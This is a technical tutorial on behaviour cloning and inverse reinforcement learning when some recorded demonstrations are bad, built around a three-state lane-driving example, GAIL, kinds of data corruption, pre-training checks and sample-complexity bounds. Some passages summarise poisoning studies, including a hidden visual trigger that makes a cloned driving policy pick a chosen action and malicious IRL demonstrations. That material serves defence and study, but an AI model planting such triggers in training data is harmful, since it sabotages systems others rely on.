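# Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning when some of the demonstrations are bad

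## Learning from demonstrations with and without a simulator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recorded examples of someone performing it. It suits tasks where good behaviour is easy to demonstrate but hard to define as a score. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of ALVINN, a 1988 driving system that learned by mimicking human drivers. They also count training language models on existing text as imitation learning.

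The two main ways to learn from demonstrations are behaviour cloning (BC) and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). BC fits a model that predicts the recorded action from the situation. IRL infers a reward from the recordings, a numerical score that would make the recorded behaviour worth choosing. It then trains a program to collect as much of that reward as it can, usually in a simulator. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes BC as addressing "how" an expert acts and IRL as addressing "why".

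Much of the theory assumes that the demonstrations are good, but datasets collected from people at work contain lapses of attention, logging faults and whole runs by operators who did the job badly. The choice of method for such a dataset often depends on whether a simulator is worth having. It is not obvious that one is, because plain IRL can imitate a bad operator as faithfully as BC does, so any benefit must come from how the simulator is used.

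### A car in a lane

A small driving task illustrates the basic terms. Each second, a car is in one of three *states*: the centre of its lane, the edge, or the grass verge. The driver has two *actions*, holding the wheel straight or steering towards the middle. Holding in the centre keeps the car there with probability 0.8, but the road slopes, so the car drifts to the edge with probability 0.2. Holding at the edge puts the car on the verge, and holding on the verge leaves it there. Steering moves the car from the verge to the edge and from the edge to the centre, but steering from the centre overshoots to the edge.

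These rules are the *transitions*. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which makes the task a Markov decision process. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in one run. Each decision earns a reward of 1 if taken on the road and 0 if taken on the verge, and the total over a run is the *return*. The learner never sees this reward. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *demonstration*, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them. The good driver's policy is to hold in the centre and steer at the edge.

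### Behaviour cloning

Let the dataset contain n recorded pairs of a state and an action. BC looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimising the average negative log-likelihood:

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Suppose the good driver's record has 100 decisions, 88 of them "centre, hold" and 12 of them "edge, steer". A policy that gives probability 0.9 to the driver's own choice in both states has a loss of 0.11. A policy that gives probability 0.9 to "hold" in both states has a loss of 0.37, and the whole difference comes from the 12 decisions at the edge.

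For larger tasks, the policy is usually a neural network. Training repeatedly takes a batch of pairs, computes the loss and adjusts the weights to lower it, all without moving the car. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained their BC baseline this way, using batches of 128 pairs. They set aside 30% of the data and stopped training when the error on that part no longer fell.

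With only three states, a neural network is unnecessary. The loss is lowest when, in each state, the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyses this policy under the name MIMIC-EMP. If a quarter of the recorded decisions at the edge were "hold", the clone would hold there a quarter of the time.

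The good driver never goes onto the verge, so the record has no rows for it, and the loss does not constrain what the clone does there. If a small fitting error makes the clone hold once at the edge, it lands on the grass, where a wrong action keeps it there. This is called compounding error, because a mistake leads to states absent from the data, where further mistakes are more likely. Rajaraman and colleagues describe it as an inability to get back on track. The error on held-out pairs does not reveal the problem, since those pairs also come from the demonstrator's states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy runs, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it reaches.

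### Inverse reinforcement learning

IRL does need the car to move. The textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, reduces most IRL algorithms to two alternating updates, one of the reward and one of the policy. For the lane the loop runs like this:

1. Propose a reward. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of features, here one weight each for the centre, the edge and the verge.
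2. Train a policy on that reward in the simulator by ordinary reinforcement learning, that is, by trying actions and favouring those that score well.
3. Run the policy and compare its feature counts with those of the demonstrations. The policy may, for example, spend far more time on the verge.
4. Lower the weight of whatever the policy does too much of, raise the weight of whatever it does too little of, and return to step 2 until the counts agree.

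A reward learned by IRL is meant to carry over to places the demonstrator never visited. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns how to cross a city from an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't tell it what to do at a junction the expert never reached. IRL might instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs.

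There is a difficulty, however. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour at all, since under it no policy beats another. Maximum-entropy IRL resolves the ambiguity by assuming as little as possible. Among all the distributions over trajectories that have the right average feature counts, it picks the most random one. In a task without chance, that distribution is

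$$p(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(w^{\top} f(\tau)\right)}{Z(w)}$$

where τ is a trajectory, f(τ) its feature counts, w the weights, and Z(w) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Where transitions involve chance, as they do in the lane, their probabilities multiply the exponential. One then chooses w to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrations' average feature count minus the model's, which is precisely the correction in step 4.

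Ho and Ermon work with a related form that does not depend on hand-picked features. They write it with costs, but in terms of a reward r it reads

$$\max_{r}\; \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[r(s,a)] - \max_{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)] + \mathrm{Ent}(\pi)\big) \Big\}$$

Here the expectations are totals over a run, and Ent(π) is the policy's entropy, or randomness. The best reward is one under which the demonstrations score well even against the strongest policy that could be trained on it. The inner maximisation is a full reinforcement learning problem, which IRL has to solve again for each candidate reward. This step requires the simulator and accounts for most of the computation.

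### Occupancy, and the adversarial version

The occupancy measure is how often a policy visits each state-action pair when it is run, and it is the easiest way to see what IRL ends up matching. Over three decisions, starting in the centre, the good driver is in the centre with probabilities 1, 0.8 and 0.84, an average of 0.88. The 0.84 is made up of 0.64 from staying there and 0.2 from steering back. A driver who always holds is in the centre with probabilities 1, 0.8 and 0.64, and has a one in five chance of being on the grass by the third decision.

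| State and action | Good driver | Driver who always holds |
|---|---|---|
| centre, hold | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| edge, steer | 0 .12 | 0 |
| edge, hold | 0 | 0.12 |
| verge, hold | 0 | 0.07 |

To get a policy's expected return, multiply each entry by the reward for that pair, add up, and multiply by H. That gives 3 for the good driver and 2.8 for the other. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under any reward whatever, which is why matching occupancy is a sensible aim for a learner that cannot see the reward. (Some authors discount later decisions or leave out the averaging. The idea is the same.)

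Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward in IRL can be any function of state and action, with no penalty on its complexity, the policy trained on the inferred reward has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. In practice the target is the occupancy measure of the dataset, including the bad runs. They also explain that an exact match with a finite dataset is undesirable, because most state-action pairs in a large task never appear in it and the learner would have to avoid all of them only for lack of data.

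Their own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), softens the match and avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each reward. It trains a classifier D alongside the policy:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda\, \mathrm{Ent}(\pi)$$

D(s,a) is the classifier's probability that a pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrations, and λ sets the weight on the policy's randomness. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy in the simulator, updates the classifier on the new and recorded pairs, and moves the policy slightly towards pairs that the classifier labels as demonstrations.

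Suppose the learner starts as the driver who always holds. The best classifier assigns each state-action pair a value D, the learner's share of the combined occupancy. D is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.88), or 0.48, for "centre, hold" and 1 for "edge, hold" and "verge, hold". With a reward of −log D, holding in the centre gets 0.73 and holding at the edge gets nothing. Steering at the edge, which so far only the demonstrator does, gets the highest reward. Once the two occupancies agree, D is one half on every pair they visit, and the classifier gives the learner no further signal. The verge needs no demonstration here because the learner goes there during training, the classifier attributes the visit to the learner, and the policy moves away from it.

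Papers differ on whether the classifier's output is high for the demonstrator or for the learner, and mixing the two conventions reverses the reward. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) makes it high for the demonstrator. It also describes GAIL as minimising a reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the occupancy measures, whereas the original objective corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The label "IRL" is a little loose for GAIL. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) discusses GAIL under IRL but notes that it does not recover the reward function. When choosing a method, the label matters less than the requirements, which GAIL shares with IRL.

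### Three levels of access

In the most restricted setting, the learner has only the recorded data, which is all BC needs. IRL also has offline versions, but Sun and van der Schaar point out that an offline learner cannot explore behaviour missing from the demonstrations.

The next level is data plus a simulator. The learner can run its own policy and see which state follows, but it gets no true reward and no advice. Rajaraman and colleagues define interaction the same way. The learner submits a state and an action and receives the next state, but the reward stays hidden. Maximum-entropy IRL and GAIL normally work at this level. Theorists sometimes make the stronger assumption that the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly. In the lane example, such a learner would know that the chance of the car drifting is 0.2, rather than only seeing it drift now and then.

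Querying the demonstrator gives the learner information that a simulator can't supply. The learner runs its policy, and the demonstrator says what they would have done in the states it reached. The standard method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), adds these answers to the data, retrains the policy by supervised learning and repeats. For example, if a driving policy strays onto the verge, the demonstrator labels that state "steer". These labels can't be obtained for a dataset whose operators have since left the company.

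The literature uses "interaction" for both querying the expert and accessing the environment. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean querying the expert along the learner's own trajectories, and notes that IRL interacts with the task without querying anyone. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) also reserves "learning with interaction" for repeated expert queries. But *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses "interaction" for the online access to the environment that IRL assumes and BC does not.

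Confusing access to a simulator with access to the demonstrator can lead to mistakes. Sun and van der Schaar call access to a dynamics model essential for controlling the learner's error and cite DAgger's error bound as support. But they note after the theorem that the bound also requires the expert to label the learner's runs, so someone with a simulator and no demonstrator cannot rely on it. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) is more explicit and describes the interactive setting as assuming much stronger access to the expert. When reading such claims, it helps to check whether the learner, after acting, receives the next state or the action the demonstrator would have taken.

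### Two meanings of sample efficiency

"Sample-efficient" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that a method needs few demonstrations or that it needs few simulator steps, and a method can be very good at one and poor at the other.

In Ho and Ermon's experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GAIL matched the demonstrator using four demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. Its average return was 4,516, compared with the demonstrator's 4,463. BC scored −494 on the same data, worse than random actions, and still reached only 3,719 with 25 demonstrations. But GAIL trained on 25 million simulated steps, in 500 rounds of 50,000, while BC used none. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL is not particularly efficient in environment interaction, and that it needed about as much as training the demonstrator from the true reward.

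Using a simulator also doesn't always reduce the number of demonstrations needed. On Reacher, a simulated arm, BC averaged −11 with four demonstrations, while GAIL averaged −67 with the same number after 10 million simulated steps (the demonstrator scored −4). All these demonstrations came from trained policies, so they were cleaner than most human recordings would be.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that GAIL's trial and error takes a lot of computation in simulation and may be risky on a physical system, where each of those 25 million steps would be a movement of a real machine. Ho and Ermon expected that starting GAIL from a policy trained by BC would considerably reduce the number of steps, since BC adds no simulator steps.

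## Finding out what kind of corruption the demonstrations contain

Ho and Ermon took their demonstrations from trained policies, so they knew how good the data were. Someone who inherits recordings of human operators usually doesn't know, and an estimate such as "about 10% of the data is bad" helps little. It could mean that operators make a mistake in one step out of ten or that one operator in ten is careless, and these problems need different fixes.

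### Five kinds of corruption

The least restrictive assumption is *arbitrary corruption of pairs*. Up to εn of the n recorded state-action pairs have wrong values, and it is unknown which ones. Any pairs can be affected, and the wrong values can be anything. Typical causes are a logger that writes zeros for the steering angle whenever its connection drops, and an export script that shifts the action column by one row in some of the files.

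*Whole trajectories from a worse policy* get into a dataset when, say, a trainee's shifts end up in the same folder as everyone else's. If δ is the share of trajectories from the worse policy and all runs have the same length, the occupancy measure of the data is a mixture:

$$\rho_{\text{data}}(s,a) = (1-\delta)\,\rho_{\text{good}}(s,a) + \delta\,\rho_{\text{bad}}(s,a)$$

*Random mistakes at each step* come from someone who knows the task but has lapses, such as a tired driver. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, define this "noisy expert" as

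$$\pi_{\eta}(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^{*}(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

where π* is the good policy, η the chance of a lapse at any step, and ν the distribution of actions during a lapse. The mixture of trajectories amounts to one coin toss per run, while the noisy expert tosses a coin at every decision.

A fleet of drivers or a crew of robot operators usually includes *several demonstrators of unequal skill*. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator i a skill level α_i and models that person's data as α_i ρ_good + (1 − α_i) ρ_bad. The skill level is the probability that a given pair from demonstrator i came from the best policy, so it applies to individual pairs rather than whole runs. The model assumes that all demonstrators share the same good and the same bad behaviour and differ only in the proportions, which is a simplification because two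 poor operators may fail in quite different ways.

In *coherent corruption*, the bad demonstrations agree with one another. For example, a crew that learned an outdated procedure might put every part neatly on the wrong tray. The cause may be innocent, as in this example, or someone may have planted the bad demonstrations. The mixture formula still applies, but ρ_bad now comes from a competent policy with the wrong goal.

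### Recording errors and execution errors

A wrong action in the log can be a recording error or an execution error. In a recording error, the demonstrator acted well but the log stored the wrong action, so the recorded states are still those of good behaviour. In an execution error, the demonstrator took the bad action, and the states that follow result from it.

The next state in the log often shows whether a bad action was a logging error or the driver's own mistake. In the lane example, if "edge, hold" is followed by the centre, the log must be wrong, because holding at the edge never leads there. If it is followed by the verge, the driver did hold. Some cases remain ambiguous. When "centre, steer" is followed by "edge", the driver may have steered by mistake, which always leads to the edge. The driver may instead have held the wheel and drifted, which happens one time in five, and the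 log recorded the wrong action.

If you can set a simulator to a chosen state, you can check a whole dataset by replaying each recorded action from its recorded state and comparing the result with the recorded next state. This needs no reward and no training. Without a simulator, you can still catch the larger errors with a few physical rules, such as that a car can't move two metres sideways in a tenth of a second.

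A run can pass the replay check and still be bad. In *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, Alipanah (2025) built malicious demonstrations that were explicitly constrained to obey the task's transitions. These demonstrations are execution errors, but all of them would replay correctly.

Execution errors can also be useful. If a good driver makes a mistake at the edge of the road, ends up on the verge and steers back, the record will include the row "verge, steer". A flawless record would not contain this row. Deleting every run that contains a mistake may therefore delete the only examples of recovery.

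### A bad share needs a unit

If a demonstrator makes independent mistakes with probability 0.05 at each decision, a run of 100 decisions is free of mistakes with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the average run contains five mistakes. If instead 5% of the runs are bad and the rest are perfect, 95% of the runs are free of mistakes. The table shows what "5% bad" could mean for 1,000 runs of 100 decisions each.

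| What the 5% refers to | Wrong pairs out of 100,000 | Runs without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| steps, independently | about 5,000 | about 6 |
| trajectories, wrong at every step | 5,000 | 950 |
| trajectories, wrong at one step in five | 1,000 | 950 |
| pairs, in any pattern | 5,000 | anywhere from 0 to 950 |

If each step is independently a mistake with probability η, the share of H-step runs with at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − η)^H. At H = 100, η must be below 0.7% for half the runs to be free of mistakes. Discarding imperfect runs is therefore sensible if only a few operators were bad, but if everyone was slightly careless, it would leave too few runs to learn from.

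Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, distinguishes the share of trajectories that someone has altered from the share of steps altered within each. If all trajectories are the same length, the share of wrong state-action pairs is the share of altered trajectories multiplied by the average share of steps altered within them. However, bad trajectories are often longer because the operator wanders before reaching the goal. If they are three times as long as good ones and make up 20% of the trajectories, they supply 43% of the pairs.

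A correct average error rate can hide much higher rates in the states that matter. Suppose one run in ten in the lane dataset comes from the driver who always holds, with three decisions per run. Only 1.9% of all state-action pairs are then wrong, and only 3.6% of runs contain a wrong action, because this driver makes no mistake until the car drifts. But 10% of the decisions at the edge are wrong, and all of the decisions on the verge are wrong.

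A published noise level can be higher than the rate of mistakes. In *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards* (Perdikis, 2023), a noise probability of 0.7 means that the simulated expert picks one of four actions at random at 70% of steps. The random pick is sometimes right, so where only one action is correct, the chance of a mistake is 0.7 × ¾, or about 53%.

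### What the data can't settle

Suppose half the runs in a dataset go to destination A and half to destination B, all of them well driven. Either A was the intended destination and the runs to B are bad, or the reverse. The occupancy measure of the data is ½ρ_A + ½ρ_B in both cases, so the two possibilities produce identical data.

No learning method can get around this, however many runs it has. If a method chooses A with probability p, it is right with probability p when A was intended and 1 − p when B was, so in one of the two cases it is right at most half the time. A simulator doesn't help, because the roads are the same in both cases and the reward stays hidden. Driving in it shows which turns lead to A and which to B, but not where the demonstrators should have gone. Asking a reliable demonstrator once which way to turn at the fork would settle it.

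The problem also arises when the split is uneven. If 70% of the runs go to A, the data are equally consistent with those runs being bad and with the other 30% being bad.

Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires an assumption about how the two are related, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard assumption before the inferred reward becomes wrong. A demonstrator who competently pursues the wrong goal is a hard case, because the behaviour looks entirely rational.

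A tie can also arise at a single state. Suppose the good policy always takes the same action there, and a lapse, which happens with probability η, produces any particular action with probability at most ρ. The right action then appears at least 1 − η of the time, and any wrong one at most ηρ of the time. The right action is sure to be the most frequent only if η(1 + ρ) is below 1. If all lapses produce the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and the limit on η is one half. At that limit the two actions are equally common, and querying the same demonstrator again doesn't show which is right. If lapses spread evenly over ten actions, the limit is about 91%. Sriraman and colleagues reach the same condition for a learner that can query the noisy demonstrator but doesn't know the noise. The number of queries in their guarantee grows without bound as η(1 + ρ) approaches 1.

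Four kinds of extra information can break a tie:

- **A majority of good data.** If most runs are good, the larger group is the right one. According to Pan and colleagues, the method called robust imitation learning relies on this. The assumption can't resolve an even split, and it picks the wrong destination when bad runs dominate.
- **Rankings.** If someone who knows the task says that a run to A is better than a run to B, the example is solved. The person needn't be able to perform the task or explain the judgement.
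- **Demonstrator identity.** Suppose Ann sends 80% of her runs to A and Ben sends 40% of his, and they recorded equally many. Runs to A then come from Ann two times out of three, and runs to B from Ben three times out of four. Such differences let a method separate two kinds of behaviour without any quality labels, though only if the demonstrators differ in skill. They don't show which kind is good, since Ann is the better driver if A was intended and the worse one if it was B. Pan and colleagues, whose method uses identity in this way, need at least one answer from an expert to decide.
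- **A few checked labels.** Dasgupta starts from a small set of demonstrations known to be clean and measures the others against it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* describes requiring clean subsets or confidence rankings as impractical, and instead estimates each demonstrator's skill from the data. Such a method still has to assume how low skill shows up in behaviour. If unskilled demonstrators act erratically, their demonstrations stand out, but skilled demonstrators who were given the wrong instructions would look like experts.

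### Evidence on coherent corruption

Experiments suggest that agreement among the mistakes can matter more than their number. Perdikis gave maximum-entropy IRL 200 simulated runs on a 5×5 grid and repeated each test 100 times. When the expert took random actions independently at each step, the inferred reward failed to lead to the goal in only 2 repetitions at a noise probability of 0.7 and 17 at 0.8. When he instead distorted the policy, so that the same states had the same fault in all 200 runs, failures began at a probability of 0.05. Repeated mistakes do more damage because they look like preferences, whereas independent ones partly cancel over many runs. The contrast is large, but this is a bachelor's thesis on a very small task, so the thresholds won't transfer.

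The clearest results on a real robot come from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who tested ways to make a trained policy forget particular demonstrations in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. They collected 130 demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a cup to a target. In 30 of them, the operator released the cup in the wrong place, which knocked over the target object. The motion in these 30 was smooth and plausible, but the aim was consistently wrong. They trained two policies, ACT and π0.5, by supervised learning on all 130 demonstrations and again on the 100 good ones. ACT predicts actions in blocks of 50, and π0.5 is a pretrained three-billion-parameter model that they adapted to the task. They also trained a third policy on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a goal, after mirroring 80 of the 286 runs so that they pushed towards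 a mirrored goal.

| Policy and task | Without the wrong runs | With the wrong runs |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, real cup task | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| π0.5, real cup task | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Diffusion policy, simulated PushT | 72.6% | 57.9% |

The 30 bad demonstrations made up 23% of the cup dataset and reduced success by 75 and 85 percentage points. Of π0.5's 18 failures, 17 were the same sway and knock, so the policy had learned the wrong release and was not just imprecise. Each robot result comes from 20 trials of one task. The gaps are too wide for chance alone to explain, but the team tested the policies one after another, so conditions may have drifted between sessions.

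In PushT, a slightly larger share of bad runs, 28%, did much less harm. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the structure of the bad runs may partly explain the difference. The wrong cup runs begin like the good ones and branch off late, in a window that covers only 8.6% of their frames. If all runs are about equally long, that window is about 2% of the whole dataset. The mirrored PushT runs differ from the clean ones in both states and actions, which gives a policy some way to tell them apart.

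Alipanah tested deliberate corruption of maximum-entropy IRL, using 1,000 trajectories in each of two small grid worlds. The malicious policy earned as little true reward as possible while keeping its feature counts within a set distance of the expert's. She also generated random runs under the same limit for comparison. In CliffWorld, where a wrong step means a fall, 10% malicious runs did about as much damage as 50% random ones. The damage was smaller in Four Rooms, a larger map with milder penalties and more time to recover. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) reports that 10% malicious runs lowered return by about 10 units, and that the drop shrinks when the malicious runs have to stay very close to the expert's feature counts.

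A formula in the thesis explains these numbers. If the learner matches the average features of the data and the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, its expected return is

$$V_{\text{learned}} = (1-\delta)\,V_{\text{good}} + \delta\,V_{\text{bad}}$$

The loss is then δ(V_good − V_bad), which is proportional to δ, the share of bad runs. A loss of 10 at δ = 0.1 means that the malicious runs scored about 100 below the expert's. The loss was large because each malicious run scored so badly, not because IRL magnified their effect. By the same formula, if 10% malicious runs and 50% random runs do equal damage, a malicious run falls five times as far below the expert's score as a random one. In the abstract of their conference paper, Alipanah and Pant give a lower ratio of up to three.

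### Why average return can hide a fault

Some faults don't show up in testing the way a loss proportional to the bad share would. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) altered the images in 2.31% of a dataset from a car-racing game so that a small visual cue appeared with one particular action. They left the actions unchanged, so a check of the action column would find nothing. The BC policy trained on the altered data earned an average reward of 839, compared with 841 for a policy trained on clean data. But when the cue was in view, the policy trained on the altered data chose the associated action about 96% of the time, compared with 31% for the clean policy.

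Average return weights each situation by how often it occurs in the test. If a fault occurs in a share q of runs and lowers the return by c each time, the average falls by qc. A fault that removed the whole reward in one run out of 500 would lower an average of 841 by 1.7, about the standard error that Kalra and colleagues report for their clean policy. The cue never appeared in their ordinary tests, so q was zero and no number of extra test runs would have revealed the problem. The harm also depended on when the cue appeared. Average reward fell from 833 to 795 when it appeared at random moments, and to −4,732 when it appeared at critical moments.

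Accidental faults can be just as selective. In the cup task, π0.5 trained on all 130 demonstrations succeeded at two of the 20 starting positions, the only two where the wrong motion was absent. The policy would have passed a test that used only those positions. It is therefore worth reporting results by starting position, operator and type of situation alongside the overall average.

### Checks before training

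The most useful check is for someone who knows the intended task to watch a random sample of runs. This reviewer has information that the data lack, so they can recognise a tidy run to the wrong destination. They shouldn't see the operator's name, since reputations influence judgements. Sampling whole runs is better than sampling single steps. Mistakes in one run tend to be related, so 2,000 steps from 20 runs give much less information than 2,000 independent steps would.

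If k of the m sampled runs are bad, the estimate is p̂ = k/m, and the Wilson formula gives an interval around it:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Li and colleagues use this interval for their success rates, and it works equally well for a bad share. Five bad runs out of 20 give an interval from 11% to 47%, which is too wide to tell a minor nuisance from a dataset that is nearly half bad. With 25 out of 100 it narrows to between 18% and 34%. A spotless sample is also weaker evidence than it seems, because no bad runs out of 20 is still compatible with a bad share of 16%. To bring that upper limit down to 5%, one needs about 73 runs without a bad one.

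The reviewer should also note how many steps were wrong in each bad run and where they occurred. A few wrong steps in almost every run point to lapses, while a few runs that are wrong throughout point to a worse policy. Repeating the same wrong action in the same situation suggests a coherent fault, however many steps are wrong in total.

The next step is to compare the demonstrators by their share of bad runs in the sample, the length of their runs, and their actions in situations that everyone met, such as the edge of the lane. The comparison has to be between similar jobs, since an operator who always got the difficult ones will look worse than one who didn't. Small samples are a problem here too. If an operator has ten runs in the sample and none are bad, the upper limit on that operator's share of bad runs is still 28%. If nobody stored the operators' names, the date, shift or machine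 may serve as a rough substitute.

Looking for clusters can reveal groups that nobody thought to label. Alipanah trained a neural network to compress each trajectory into a few numbers and plotted the results. Expert and malicious runs formed separate groups in Four Rooms but separated less clearly in CliffWorld, where the malicious runs did more damage. Li and colleagues ranked demonstrations by a suspicion score based on training loss, and it too worked better on easy cases than on realistic ones. On a simulated task with 240 demonstrations, 60 of them deliberately corrupted, the 60 most suspicious were exactly the corrupted ones. When the bad data came from people who were worse at the task, only 43% of the 60 most suspicious demonstrations were theirs. A detector that works on artificial corruption may therefore miss many of the demonstrations that are bad because the demonstrator was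 less skilled.

Clusters can mislead because, as Dasgupta points out, a few wrong moves at key states can leave a run very close to the clean ones, while a new and better way of doing the task can look far from them. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* gives the example of drivers who adopt different strategies under identical conditions, a variety that can enrich the data. A separate cluster is therefore a reason to watch some of its runs, but not enough reason to delete it. A fault may occupy only a small part of each run, so it helps to cluster short segments, or the actions taken in similar states, as well as whole trajectories.

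The verdicts from the inspected runs are worth storing with the dataset. Some repair methods need checked labels, which these verdicts can provide, and any verdicts held back from the repair can be used to test whether it removed the right runs.

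## How many clean demonstrations each approach needs

To measure the harm done by bad demonstrations, we need to know how well the same method would have done with good ones. So we assume for now that every demonstration comes from the good driver. We measure the *shortfall*, which is the demonstrator's expected return minus the learner's, and write N for the number of demonstrations, each a complete run.

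### Why mistakes compound

Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability p in any state that the demonstrator visits. In the worst case of compounding error, one wrong action leaves it lost for the rest of the run. The first mistake comes at step t with probability p(1 − p)^(t−1), and it costs the reward of that step and all later ones, at most H − t + 1. Adding up over the run gives

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} p(1-p)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \frac{H(H+1)}{2}\,p$$

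The shortfall can therefore grow with the square of the horizon. With p = 0.001, it is 1.25 for 50 decisions and 4.9 for 100, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the shortfall. If the clone could recover immediately from every mistake, the shortfall would be only 0.05 for 50 decisions and 0.1 for 100.

Rajaraman and colleagues work out how p depends on the data for a *tabular* task, which has S separate states, and where knowing the right action in one state doesn't help the learner guess it in another. They also let the right action change from step to step, so the learner knows what to do in a state at step t only if some demonstration visited that state at step t. If the demonstrator is in the state at that step with probability v, all N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − v)^N. The state then adds v(1 − v)^N to the clone's chance of a mistake, and that amount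 is at most 0.37/N for any v. Over all S states, p is at most 0.37S/N, and the shortfall is at most about 0.18SH²/N.

### What known transitions are worth

Apart from the constant, no method can improve on SH²/N for every tabular task if it has only recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that this remains true even if the learner can query the demonstrator. Knowing the transition probabilities does help, at least when the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. Their algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD, works as follows:

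1. Split the demonstrations into two halves, and copy the demonstrator in every state that appears in the first half.
2. In the second half, find the runs that leave those states, and count how often they visit each state-action pair from then on.
3. Choose the remaining actions so that the learner's own runs, after leaving the copied states, give the same counts. The learner can compute its counts from the transition probabilities.

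In the lane, such a learner can use the fact that steering on the verge leads back to the edge, although no demonstration shows it. A mistake then affects a few steps rather than the rest of the run. MIMIC-MD's shortfall is at most a constant times the smaller of H√(S/N) and SH^{3/2}/N. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) showed that the power 3/2 is the best possible once a task has three or more states, and that the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

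GAIL and similar methods skip the copying and match the occupancy measure of the data everywhere. With known transitions, this plain matching has the guarantee H√(S/N). Take a task with 100 states, 50 decisions and at most one unit of reward per decision, and set all the unknown constants to one:

| Demonstrations | BC | Plain occupancy matching | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
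| 5,000 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 250,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

A shortfall of 50 is the whole return, so BC has no guarantee at all below 5,000 demonstrations. To get within 10% of the full return, a shortfall of 5, BC needs 50,000 demonstrations and MIMIC-MD needs about 7,100, fewer by a factor of √50. Plain matching does better than BC until 250,000 demonstrations, where it loses its advantage because its error falls only as 1/√N. The absolute numbers are unreliable. With the constant of 0.18 from the derivation above, BC would need about 9,400 demonstrations instead of 50,000, and all of these figures are for the hardest tasks that the theory allows.

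The saving also depends on how consistently the demonstrator acts. When the demonstrator's actions vary, Rajaraman and colleagues had no better guarantee with known transitions than without them. When the demonstrator's policy is optimal for the true reward, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues reduced the growth from H^{3/2} to H in the family of tasks that had been hardest. Assuming an optimal demonstrator does not help when the transitions are unknown, and a dataset with bad demonstrations violates that assumption.

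### Behaviour cloning without the horizon

A later result looks incompatible with these bounds. Let Π be the policy class, meaning the set of policies that the learner can choose from, and let R be the largest total reward that a run can earn. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume that Π contains the demonstrator's policy and that this policy involves no randomness. They prove that BC with the logarithmic loss then achieves, with 95% probability,

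$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(40\,|\Pi|)}{N}$$

The horizon does not appear in it.

The proof uses the chance that the clone disagrees with the demonstrator anywhere in a run. Until the first disagreement, both pass through the same states, so this chance is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. The proof therefore avoids the factor of H that the classical argument adds when it moves from the demonstrator's states to the clone's. A run with a disagreement loses at most R in reward. Minimising the log loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole runs, and standard statistical results show that its error shrinks as log|Π|/N.

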